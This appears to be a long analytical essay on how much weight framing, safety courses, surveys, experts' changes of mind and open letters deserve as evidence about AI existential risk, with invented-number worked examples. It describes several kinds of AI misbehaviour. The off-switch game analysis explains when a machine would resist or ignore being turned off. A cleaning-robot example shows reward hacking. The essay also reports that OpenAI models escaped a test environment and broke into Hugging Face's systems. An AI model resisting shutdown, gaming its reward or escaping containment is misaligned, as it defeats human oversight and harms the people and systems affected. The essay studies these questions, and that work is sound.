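Researchers can't judge a risk well until they have examined it, and whether they examine it depends partly on how someone presents it. Framing is the wording, examples or context used to present a risk, apart from the evidence for it. A professor who expresses a worry as an equation, publishes it where colleagues will read it and assigns it as homework can change what many researchers think about without finding any new evidence about the risk. An analyst who sees those researchers working on the problem a few years later may wrongly assume that they discovered something alarming.

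### The same argument in a different chapter

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, is a good example. In the third edition (2010), they discussed the danger in the second-to-last chapter, on philosophical foundations. They listed six risks, beginning with unemployment and ending with the possibility that AI's success might mean the end of the human race. They also explained that it is hard to give a machine the right goal, since one told to minimise human suffering might decide to kill everyone, because dead people don't suffer.

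In the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig moved this problem to the first chapter. Earlier editions had described AI as building machines that pursue an objective supplied by their designers. Russell and Norvig now call this the "standard model" and warn that it fails when designers get the objective wrong. Later chapters on decision-making treat a machine's uncertainty about what people want as an ordinary technical topic. Russell may have become more worried between editions because AI had improved so much. But the central argument was already in chapter 26 of the third edition, and students are much more likely to read chapter 1.

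Russell also described the danger differently. In his 2014 essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, he worried about machines that make excellent decisions in pursuit of an objective that omits something people care about, rather than machines that become conscious or start to hate people. King Midas had the same problem when his wish was granted literally.

An example with invented numbers shows why this might get worse as machines improve. A machine divides 100 hours between two tasks that people care about, but its objective counts only the first. People's satisfaction is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each task, so an even split gives them 50. A weak machine that shifts the split to 60 and 40 lowers their satisfaction to about 49, and probably nobody notices. A strong machine that reaches 100 and 0 lowers it to zero, although the designer made the same mistake in both cases.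 This result assumes that people can't do without the neglected task. If more of one task could fully make up for less of the other, the strong machine would do no harm.

Researchers can also work on a problem stated this way. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, analyzes when a machine would let a person turn it off. Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person stops the plan exactly when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that wants what the person wants, but is unsure what that is, therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e.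 This falls below 2 once e exceeds 40%, and the machine should then ignore the person. A machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting.

About a third of Field's respondents agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. They and their critics can use the off-switch game to argue more specifically about how uncertain real systems will be about their goals and how reliable their supervisors will be. The game provides no estimate of how likely companies are to build machines that resist being turned off.

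People can accept Russell's argument without giving the problem it describes much priority. The 2016 round of ESPAI presented the argument to researchers, and about 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But more than 60% thought the problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

### Turning the danger into research problems

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five other researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley did something similar for machine-learning researchers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote about accidents, and said that nobody needs to invoke extreme scenarios involving superintelligence to discuss them productively. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

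| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away something valuable because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out mopping methods and put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Use habits from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

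*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and credits *Concrete Problems* with turning their concerns into a technical agenda. That agenda let researchers who would never have read a book about superintelligence run experiments on reward hacking and publish them at the conferences they already attended.

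A researcher can spend years on distributional shift because driverless cars fail in snow, and never consider whether AI could permanently escape human control. A count of safety papers would include her work, although it doesn't show what she thinks of the risk claim. Four years after *Concrete Problems*, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) still observed that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They chose to discuss the subject openly and wrote for researchers already somewhat interested in it.

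Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later described the two audiences that such work has to connect. His *More is Different for AI* (2022) contrasts "Engineering" and "Philosophy" approaches to safety. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. People who take the philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible today, such as Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips.

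Engineers and philosophers both worry about badly chosen objectives, but engineers cite Facebook's recommender system, while philosophers cite arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They also disagree about which failures matter. An engineer may consider a driverless car's mistakes in unfamiliar conditions a central safety problem. A philosopher may expect more training data to fix these mistakes, and worry instead about tasks for which people could never supply the right answers.

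Steinhardt began mostly as an engineer, and he estimated that the median machine-learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for the philosophical approach. He argued that engineers should have more sympathy for it because of evidence from their own field. Machine-learning systems have repeatedly changed in kind when developers made them larger, so future systems will probably fail in ways that no current system does. Some of those failures might appear too quickly for a wait-and-see approach to work. He also thought that philosophers badly underrated experiments, because findings about current systems often apply to later ones.

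This changes more than the wording, because the history of qualitative changes is evidence that gives researchers who had ignored it a reason to reconsider. An analyst can examine that evidence directly, but it supports expecting surprises more than expecting catastrophe, since a system that changes unexpectedly could become easier or harder to control.

Machine-learning researchers who accept such an invitation may define the problem too much in terms of their own field. A commenter on *More is Different for AI* complained that people concerned about existential risk treat every safety problem as a potential machine-learning research problem, when real engineering would involve many more disciplines.

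### What university courses teach

Students at several well-known universities can now study AI safety for credit. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) looked at examples from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, among others. These courses usually taught how AI models work, then safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and then how to test systems and propose remedies. The Japanese courses they examined focused more on ethics and general literacy. Newer offerings include the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* lecture course for master's students in summer 2026 and Oxford's five-day *AI Safety and Alignment* course in October 2025, which had Yoshua Bengio among its guest lecturers. MAIA, a student group at MIT, runs an eight-week reading group called *AI Safety Fundamentals*, which covers the technical problems and the evidence for them. These examples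 don't show what share of computer science students take such a course.

A course's title is also a poor guide to how much attention the risk claim gets. In the seven-week course that Tan and colleagues taught in Japan in 2024, students learned about false outputs and attacks on chatbots as well as alignment. Of the 35 students, 19 answered a questionnaire at the end, and 16 of those 19 felt they had at least somewhat learned to reason about ethics and safety. None of the questions were about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

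Harvard's first AI safety course, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, provides slightly better evidence about opinions. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, by its head teaching assistant, reports that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. To get in, students had to reproduce a result from a safety paper. For the midterm they reproduced another and added a small change of their own, and for the final they wrote a short research paper and made a poster.

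Only 21 students answered the course's own questionnaire, and the assistant used ChatGPT to summarise their comments. Many said the course had refined their understanding and helped them tell speculative concerns from concrete technical problems. Some had not radically changed their general stance but felt better informed. Others planned to do safety research, or said the course had confirmed an existing interest. The staff chose students partly for their interest, so the students' later careers can't show how much the course changed them.

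Several students also wanted more time to question the guest speakers and challenge contested claims. Students who get that time will have heard objections as well as arguments, so their later opinions are better evidence about AI risk.

### Liking a text and changing one's mind

Two small experiments measured how AI researchers respond to different presentations of the risk. Collin Burns and Gates, who had interviewed 97 researchers in 2022, showed eight introductions to AI safety to randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences. According to *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, 28 to 30 people rated each one on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

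Five of the eight were by the AI researchers Steinhardt, Russell, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Paul Christiano. Gates gave one of the talks. The other two were by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy. Where the ratings were too close to separate, the table gives a range of places.

| Introduction | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, first posts of *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
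| Gates, talk on researchers' perceptions of AI | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano, talk on current alignment work | 6–7 | not given | 4–7 |
| Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
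| Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Researchers mostly preferred technical texts by people in their own field. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They responded poorly to the materials that people in the effective altruism movement liked best.

However, the texts differed in content as well as style. Readers discussing *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* pointed out that Steinhardt's winning posts hardly mention existential risk. One suggested that a text about something else could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field and hear the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. A third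 reader agreed, and wanted the study to ask people how much each text had changed their minds.

The author's reputation may matter too. One reader proposed giving researchers the same texts under different authors' names, because people may call an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. Gates agreed that status was probably important but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to test it. Reputation can't have been the only factor, since Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and his talk was among the least liked. Participants probably also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, though Gates saw no sign that this had made them less critical.

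Field did measure beliefs before and after reading, by asking AI experts to rate the same nine statements about AI each time. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were Russell's essay, an extract from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which gives a general warning about technology, and an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which gives a vivid account of the near future of AI. The fourth, which served as a baseline, was a *Wired* article about misuse of AI that did not discuss existential risk. Of the 111 respondents, 87 reached the final part of the survey.

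Respondents found Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing of the four texts. The same essay ranked in the middle in Gates's study, so a text's reception depends a good deal on what researchers compare it with. Field found a slight shift towards concern about catastrophic risks, but it was not clear enough to show that any of the texts had changed people's beliefs.

Field takes the small shifts as a sign that people hold robust worldviews, but his experiment was too small to establish this. With 87 people, each text had about 22 readers. If answers before and after reading correlated at 0.8, he would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if one moved its readers roughly 0.6 points further than the other on a five-point scale. That is more than a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether people overstate catastrophic risks.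 Few texts that take under five minutes to read would shift opinions that much.

Some of the readers' objections were also about evidence rather than presentation. One reader complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, and another about the idea that enough computing power automatically produces human-level intelligence. The writer would have to answer such objections, because better framing should not remove them.

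### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Soares, the president of MIRI, report larger changes after a much longer presentation. The event was a public talk on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

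Attendees answered ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment, but were told to assume that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. This brings the question closer to the risk claim, although unimpeded companies could still do a lot of safety work. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because it could only move by a whole range. Most of the 89 (54 people) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

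| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These people were not a sample of AI researchers. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and only eight were academics of any kind. The "experts" were people who considered themselves expert in the arguments, and the fall in that group comes from two people.

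Newcomers moved most, which makes sense because the others had already heard most of the arguments. But newcomers may also be the easiest to impress, and anyone who has just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares consider this further evidence of genuine belief change, but a persuasive speech for a false claim could have the same effect.

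They also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 favouring the hypothesis that attendees who changed their answers were more likely to move up than down, over the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that the event changed what attendees said, but not that AI is dangerous. To assess the risk claim, an analyst would need to compare how likely the same result was if AI is dangerous and if it is not. A practised speaker would probably have moved this audience in both cases, so that ratio is close to 1, and the analyst should judge the book's arguments directly.

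### Does talk of extinction put researchers off?

If researchers dislike texts about existential risk, one response is to stop presenting AI safety as mainly about that risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that this framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to overlook everyday failures, and cause people who doubt the extreme predictions to resist safety measures in general.

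A review of what AI safety researchers work on covered 383 papers, selected from a search of two databases of mainly peer-reviewed papers and from the references of 11 influential works. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that modify themselves or resist correction, and included a few papers on existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that about two thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical remedies.

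The review is good evidence that many people do technical safety work without discussing extinction. Its proportions are less informative, because they depend on what counts as safety. For example, a search for words beginning with "robust" will find many papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk happens, and their search ended in November 2023. They attribute the growth in papers from 2016 onwards partly to the spread of deep learning, so not all of it should be credited to *Concrete Problems*.

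The review also did not measure whether talk of extinction deters anyone. To do that, researchers would have to find people who might have worked on safety but stayed away. In a simple experiment, organisers could invite a random half of a group of doctoral students to a workshop on preventing human extinction, and the other half to the same workshop billed as being about reliable AI. They could then compare how many from each half came and what they were working on a year later. Until someone tries this, the best evidence for deterrence is the complaints in Gates's study, which come from about thirty people rating texts.

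The existential framing may be worth keeping even if it puts some people off. Researchers who join the field to fix noisy data may never move on to other problems, so the field could grow tenfold without doing much more about loss of control. It is also more honest to tell people what worries you. And extinction attracts attention, as Noema's article acknowledged even though it called extinction an extremely unlikely outcome of rogue AI. Kasirzadeh replies that such attention becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or makes the public distrust AI governance, and that visible progress on present problems could build support for long-term work.

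She also argues that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, as when aircraft inspectors learned from crashes. This argument is persuasive for failures that people survive and can study. Someone who accepts the risk claim will answer that nobody could learn from a permanent loss of control, so the lessons would have to come from smaller failures that resemble it. Steinhardt's engineers and philosophers disagree about whether today's failures do.

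Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not want researchers to ignore existential risk, and they think people with fresh perspectives could help demystify it. Their proposal and the case for the existential framing are compatible if a course or research programme covers both and labels each clearly. The labels would also help an analyst see which researchers had worked on the risk claim.

### How much weight the new attention deserves

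In the discussion of Gates's study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, one commenter was frightened by the idea of selecting arguments because they convince people rather than because they are true. The commenter warned that a technique that works equally well for true and false claims should play no part in the case for AI risk. Another replied that it was fair to influence which topics people think about, because they could still reject the conclusion, and said he would accept the same treatment from the other side.

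The commenters' disagreement affects the likelihood ratio. In the first worked example, engagement raised the estimate from 20% to 50%. Suppose an attractive framing now makes engagement likely either way, with a probability of 80% if the risk claim is true and 70% if it is false. The same engagement then raises the estimate only to 22%. This correction is needed whenever a new textbook chapter, course or funding scheme could explain the interest by itself.

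Attention to a claim becomes more useful once researchers have examined it, because each researcher's opinion then moves the analyst's estimate further in either direction. With the earlier invented figures for researchers who have and haven't examined the claim, the analyst starts at 20%. If a fifth have examined it, meeting a concerned researcher raises the estimate to 36%, and meeting an unconcerned one lowers it to 18%. If teaching increases the share to four fifths, the estimates become 46% and 11.5% respectively.

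This improvement depends on how people teach. Suppose a one-sided course leaves 90% of its students concerned if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. Learning that a graduate is concerned would then raise an estimate of 20% to only 22%, while learning that a graduate is unconcerned would lower it to 11%. Researchers' attention is therefore weak evidence about the risk when it results from framing, but it can make their later judgements much better informed if they also hear the objections and feel free to agree with them.

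## Weighing public changes of mind and open letters

One famous researcher's public change of mind, or an open letter with a thousand signatures, can get more attention than a survey of thousands. Both are harder to interpret than survey answers, because people choose when to speak or sign and know who their audience is.

### Four questions about a change of mind

A researcher who was calm for twenty years and is now worried did not enter the field because of her worry, so her opinion is free of a selection effect that distorts the views of people who were worried from the start. But some people change their minds every year whatever the facts are. If, among 10,000 researchers, 2% started to worry each year and 1% stopped, all for personal reasons, journalists could profile a newly worried researcher every other day even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

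An analyst can ask four questions to find out what a particular change is worth:

1. What did the person believe before, and why? Someone who was calm only because AI seemed far off may now simply expect it sooner.
2. What evidence do they cite, and which part of the risk claim does it support? An analyst who can examine that evidence directly should not count the person's reaction to it as well.
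3. What did the announcement cost them? People seldom give up money or friends for an opinion they don't hold, though they can sincerely hold a false one.
4. Did equally qualified colleagues see the same evidence and keep their old opinion?

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. They are useful to compare because the jury picked them for reasons unrelated to AI risk. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio said publicly that they had become worried about it, while LeCun did not.

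Hinton said he left Google that year so that he could talk freely about the dangers, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. He had been calm mainly because he thought a catastrophe was far off. He used to think it might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and by September 2026 he thought it might be ten years or less, as 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) reports. In interviews after his resignation, he explained that language models seemed to hold far more knowledge than a person does, in far fewer connections. Copies of a digital model can also share what each has learned, which brains cannot do.

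These are reasons to expect very capable machines soon, not to think they would be hard to control. Hinton's change of mind should therefore have very little effect on someone who already expects powerful AI within twenty years. He has also overestimated the speed of progress. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

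At 75, Hinton had less to lose by resigning from Google than someone with a career ahead of them. Leaving also removed a reason to keep quiet, so part of his public change of mind may have been a greater willingness to say what he already believed.

Bengio, like Hinton, lost his main reason for calm when he came to think AI might not be far off. In 2015, Popular Science consulted him and other researchers, whose answers shared the theme that there was still plenty of time. He has since said in a talk that people in the field expected AI to take decades or centuries and that it might now take only a few years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

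Bengio also described what the change felt like in an August 2023 essay on his website. He wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm, and he regretted not having paid more attention to the danger earlier. He thought that wanting to feel good about their work can keep people from looking at the danger. If he is right, some researchers' calm deserves less weight. His account is also some evidence that he did not change his mind for comfort.

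But he explained his earlier calm only after deciding it was a mistake, and people who change their minds often find psychological causes for opinions they no longer hold. A colleague who still disagrees with him may have the same wish to feel good and still have a sound argument. We could learn more by checking whether researchers with little invested in AI, such as first-year doctoral students, find the arguments for AI risk more convincing than professors do.

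LeCun saw the same language models and kept his opinion. In 2023 he agreed that machines would eventually surpass people in every field, but denied that they would dominate people just because they were smarter. He thought that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that designers could give machines safe objectives. He also considered language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Their rapid improvement since then counts against this last belief but does not affect his argument about domination. The same evidence could thus reasonably change Hinton's mind but not LeCun's, because it removed Hinton's main reason for calm and only one of LeCun's. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, so he had a commercial interest in reassuring people, but he had expressed much the same view of the risk for years.

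An example with invented numbers shows why the calculation has to include LeCun. Suppose a leading researcher who sees these models becomes publicly worried 50% of the time if the risk claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. An analyst who hears only about Hinton and Bengio gets a likelihood ratio of (0.5/0.3)², or 2.8, and raises the probability of the claim from 20% to 41%. Including LeCun, who is not worried, multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.7, which lowers it to 2.0 and the probability to 33%. Even this is too high, because the calculation treats the three as independent when they have worked together for decades.

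### The 2023 statement on extinction

Anyone who cites a letter should check its exact wording, whom the organisers invited, and how many eligible people did not sign. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers, including Hinton and Bengio, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

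The signatories did not say how large the risk was. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths, so someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly survive could still sign. The sentence they signed also covers extinction caused by people using AI as a weapon, which is not part of the risk claim. The signatures show that several hundred researchers, executives and other public figures considered the danger worth taking seriously.

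The statement can't show what proportion of experts agreed. Organisers of such statements tend to approach well-known people who they think will say yes, and unlike researchers running a survey, they have no fixed list of people to invite. Nobody can calculate anything like a response rate without knowing how many people heard about the statement and declined to sign.

Three researchers at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and a vice president at Google objected in Noema to the statement. They accepted that a superintelligent machine could cause extinction, but argued that this risk should not be a global priority. They wrote that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that AI does none of these by itself because it depends on people for electricity, chips and everything else. To do without people, it would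 need fully automated mines, power plants, factories and shipping, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

Their argument is a good reason to doubt that extinction is close, but a weaker reason to doubt the risk claim, which isn't tied to a date. Companies would have commercial reasons to take each of those steps, and a machine that could plan ahead might not reveal its intentions until the automation was complete. If so, people could take every step without noticing anything wrong.

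The four also compared the concern to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They suspected that most researchers would refuse to halt all AI research, and inferred that, at some level, these researchers consider extinction a remote possibility. The comparison is fair only to people whose concern rests on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, not to those who think the chance is 10%. Researchers' continued work is also weak evidence of what they believe, because they might keep working for fear that someone less careful would take their place.

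### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading AI companies launched another letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The letter drew 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The organisers verified the signers' identities, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. By the next day the total had passed 1,200.

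The signers warned that once companies automate AI research, progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that no company or country can easily slow down alone. Their only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan points out, they did not ask anyone to slow down now. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, was therefore wrong about the central point.

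Employees had passed the letter around before the launch, as Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, note, and two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. Since only staff of certain companies could sign, it is possible to estimate how many did not. Andrew Trask searched the list of names on launch day and compared the totals with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints the results:

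| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Over 25,000 people at these companies had not signed by that evening. Even more people were eligible, because staff of Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines also signed, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. But LinkedIn totals include people in sales, law and recruitment. If a quarter of the 26,259 do technical work and every signer is one of them, about 17% of technical staff signed.

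None of these percentages is the share of employees who are worried. Suppose 8% of worried staff sign and 0.4% of the others do. If 4.2% of all staff sign, then half of the staff are worried. If 40% of worried staff sign instead, the same total means only about a tenth are worried. A signature count can't distinguish these cases, but a confidential poll with a high response rate could.

Employees at different companies also faced different pressures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their staff could sign without annoying their employers and may even have felt that they should. This could explain some of the gap between Anthropic and Google, though Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly objected on the day of the launch, but his chief AI scientist,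 Shengjia Zhao, signed. Zhao's signature could therefore be better evidence of sincere concern than an Anthropic employee's, unless he signed without knowing what Zuckerberg would say.

### Why a signature is not a probability

Some signers published personal comments, which show how little people had to agree on to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Laura Weidinger of Google wanted society to introduce a transformative technology deliberately and did not mention survival. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

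Someone can support building tools to slow AI development without expecting a catastrophe. Suppose the tools cost 1 unit to build and, if needed, would have a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 units. The expected benefit is 500 units multiplied by the probability of needing them, so they are worth building if that probability exceeds 0.2%. The loss also need not be extinction. A wave of cyberattacks or sudden job losses could be reason enough to want more time. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% might refuse to sign because they distrust the American government or want an immediate halt.

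Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, explains that it does not spell out the full scale of the danger, so that people with different views of the risk could sign. Yet he concludes that many employees of these companies are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some surely are, but the letter can't show how many, because it was written to attract people who aren't. Besides making a procedural request, signers agreed that there was "a real risk" of losing the ability to understand or control AI. This supports part of the risk claim, though they did not say how likely the loss was or whether it would be permanent.

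The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how opinion has changed since 2023, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That letter had little support from senior staff at the leading companies, as 虎嗅网 observes. But its signers wanted an actual pause, while the 2026 signers wanted only the means to arrange one. Some of the 2026 signers might have signed their letter three years earlier if it had existed then.

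### Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton in September 2026

In early September 2026, several people issued warnings within a few days. Many readers will have thought that experts had separately reached the same conclusion.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | His resignation |
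| 8 or 9 September | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than a 10% chance within a decade that AI kills all humans | Coxon's post |
| 9 September | Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | A BBC presenter's question about the figure |
| By 10 September | Paul Christiano, safety researcher | A "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon | Coxon's warning |

It counts in Coxon's favor that he gave up a job at one of the most valuable AI companies shortly before its expected stock-market listing. He had also worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, rather than on safety, a field that tends to attract people who are already worried about AI. In the posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints, he cited rapid progress and the Hugging Face attack. But his most quoted sentence was about what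 other people believe, and he gave no probability of his own.

In IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon says that phrases such as "crunch time" were literal quotations from colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger, one of those colleagues, confirmed Coxon's description with the words "we really do earnestly believe". Coxon was therefore reporting opinions like Hubinger's, so treating the two men as separate evidence means counting some of the same opinions twice.

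Hubinger did add some information by giving a number and admitting that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the warnings were "PR and marketing" before the companies' listings, as IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports. That suspicion is more plausible for a vague warning than for an admission as specific and embarrassing as Hubinger's. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future systems that improve themselves.

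Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior people may know more about the technology, which would make their concern better evidence. They may also have joined early, when Anthropic was a small company whose founders worried about AI, in which case the pattern would be a selection effect.

The BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he believed there was a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing all humans, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. She supplied the number, and he called it not unreasonable while insisting that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Still, NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk of only 1%.

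Hinton had been giving estimates of about 10% since 2023, so he did not get his opinion from Hubinger. His answer was also not new evidence about the risk, because an analyst who knew his earlier figure would have expected him to agree and should already have included his opinion in her estimate. In the news coverage, 凤凰网科技 attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon, so someone who read that article and one about Hubinger would have counted a single estimate as two.

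This kind of double counting can greatly inflate an estimate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five such warnings would each have a likelihood ratio of 2 if it stood alone. An analyst who treats them as independent multiplies the ratios to get 32, which raises a 20% estimate to 89%. But if each warning after the first has a ratio of only 1.1, because the speakers were already known to be worried and were responding to the first, the combined ratio is 2.9 and the estimate rises to only 42%. People also choose whether to respond. An Anthropic employee who thought Coxon was exaggerating could easily have stayed silent, and nobody polled the rest of the staff.

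Christiano may deserve more than 1.1. He had long taken the danger seriously, but he said he now saw a meaningful risk in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His judgement changed, though mostly about timing. He is also not an independent voice, since he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei. Amodei published his own call for slower development on 12 September. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with him within days, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The three agreed about policy, so their replies should be counted with the signatures, not the estimates.

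Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research, and that a number is not scientific just because a scientist says it. Hinton replied in an October interview, which DoNews summarises, that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. In the same interview he put the chance of extinction over the coming decades at 10% to 20%. By his own account, the figure means roughly "a serious risk", so an analyst should not treat the difference between 10% and 20% as a measurement.

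### The objections of Khlaaf and Xing

CNN asked sceptics and supporters how software could kill everyone within ten years, in an article that Scripps News republished. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that the claim was not falsifiable, as scientific claims have to be. She also said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, was carried in on a USB drive.

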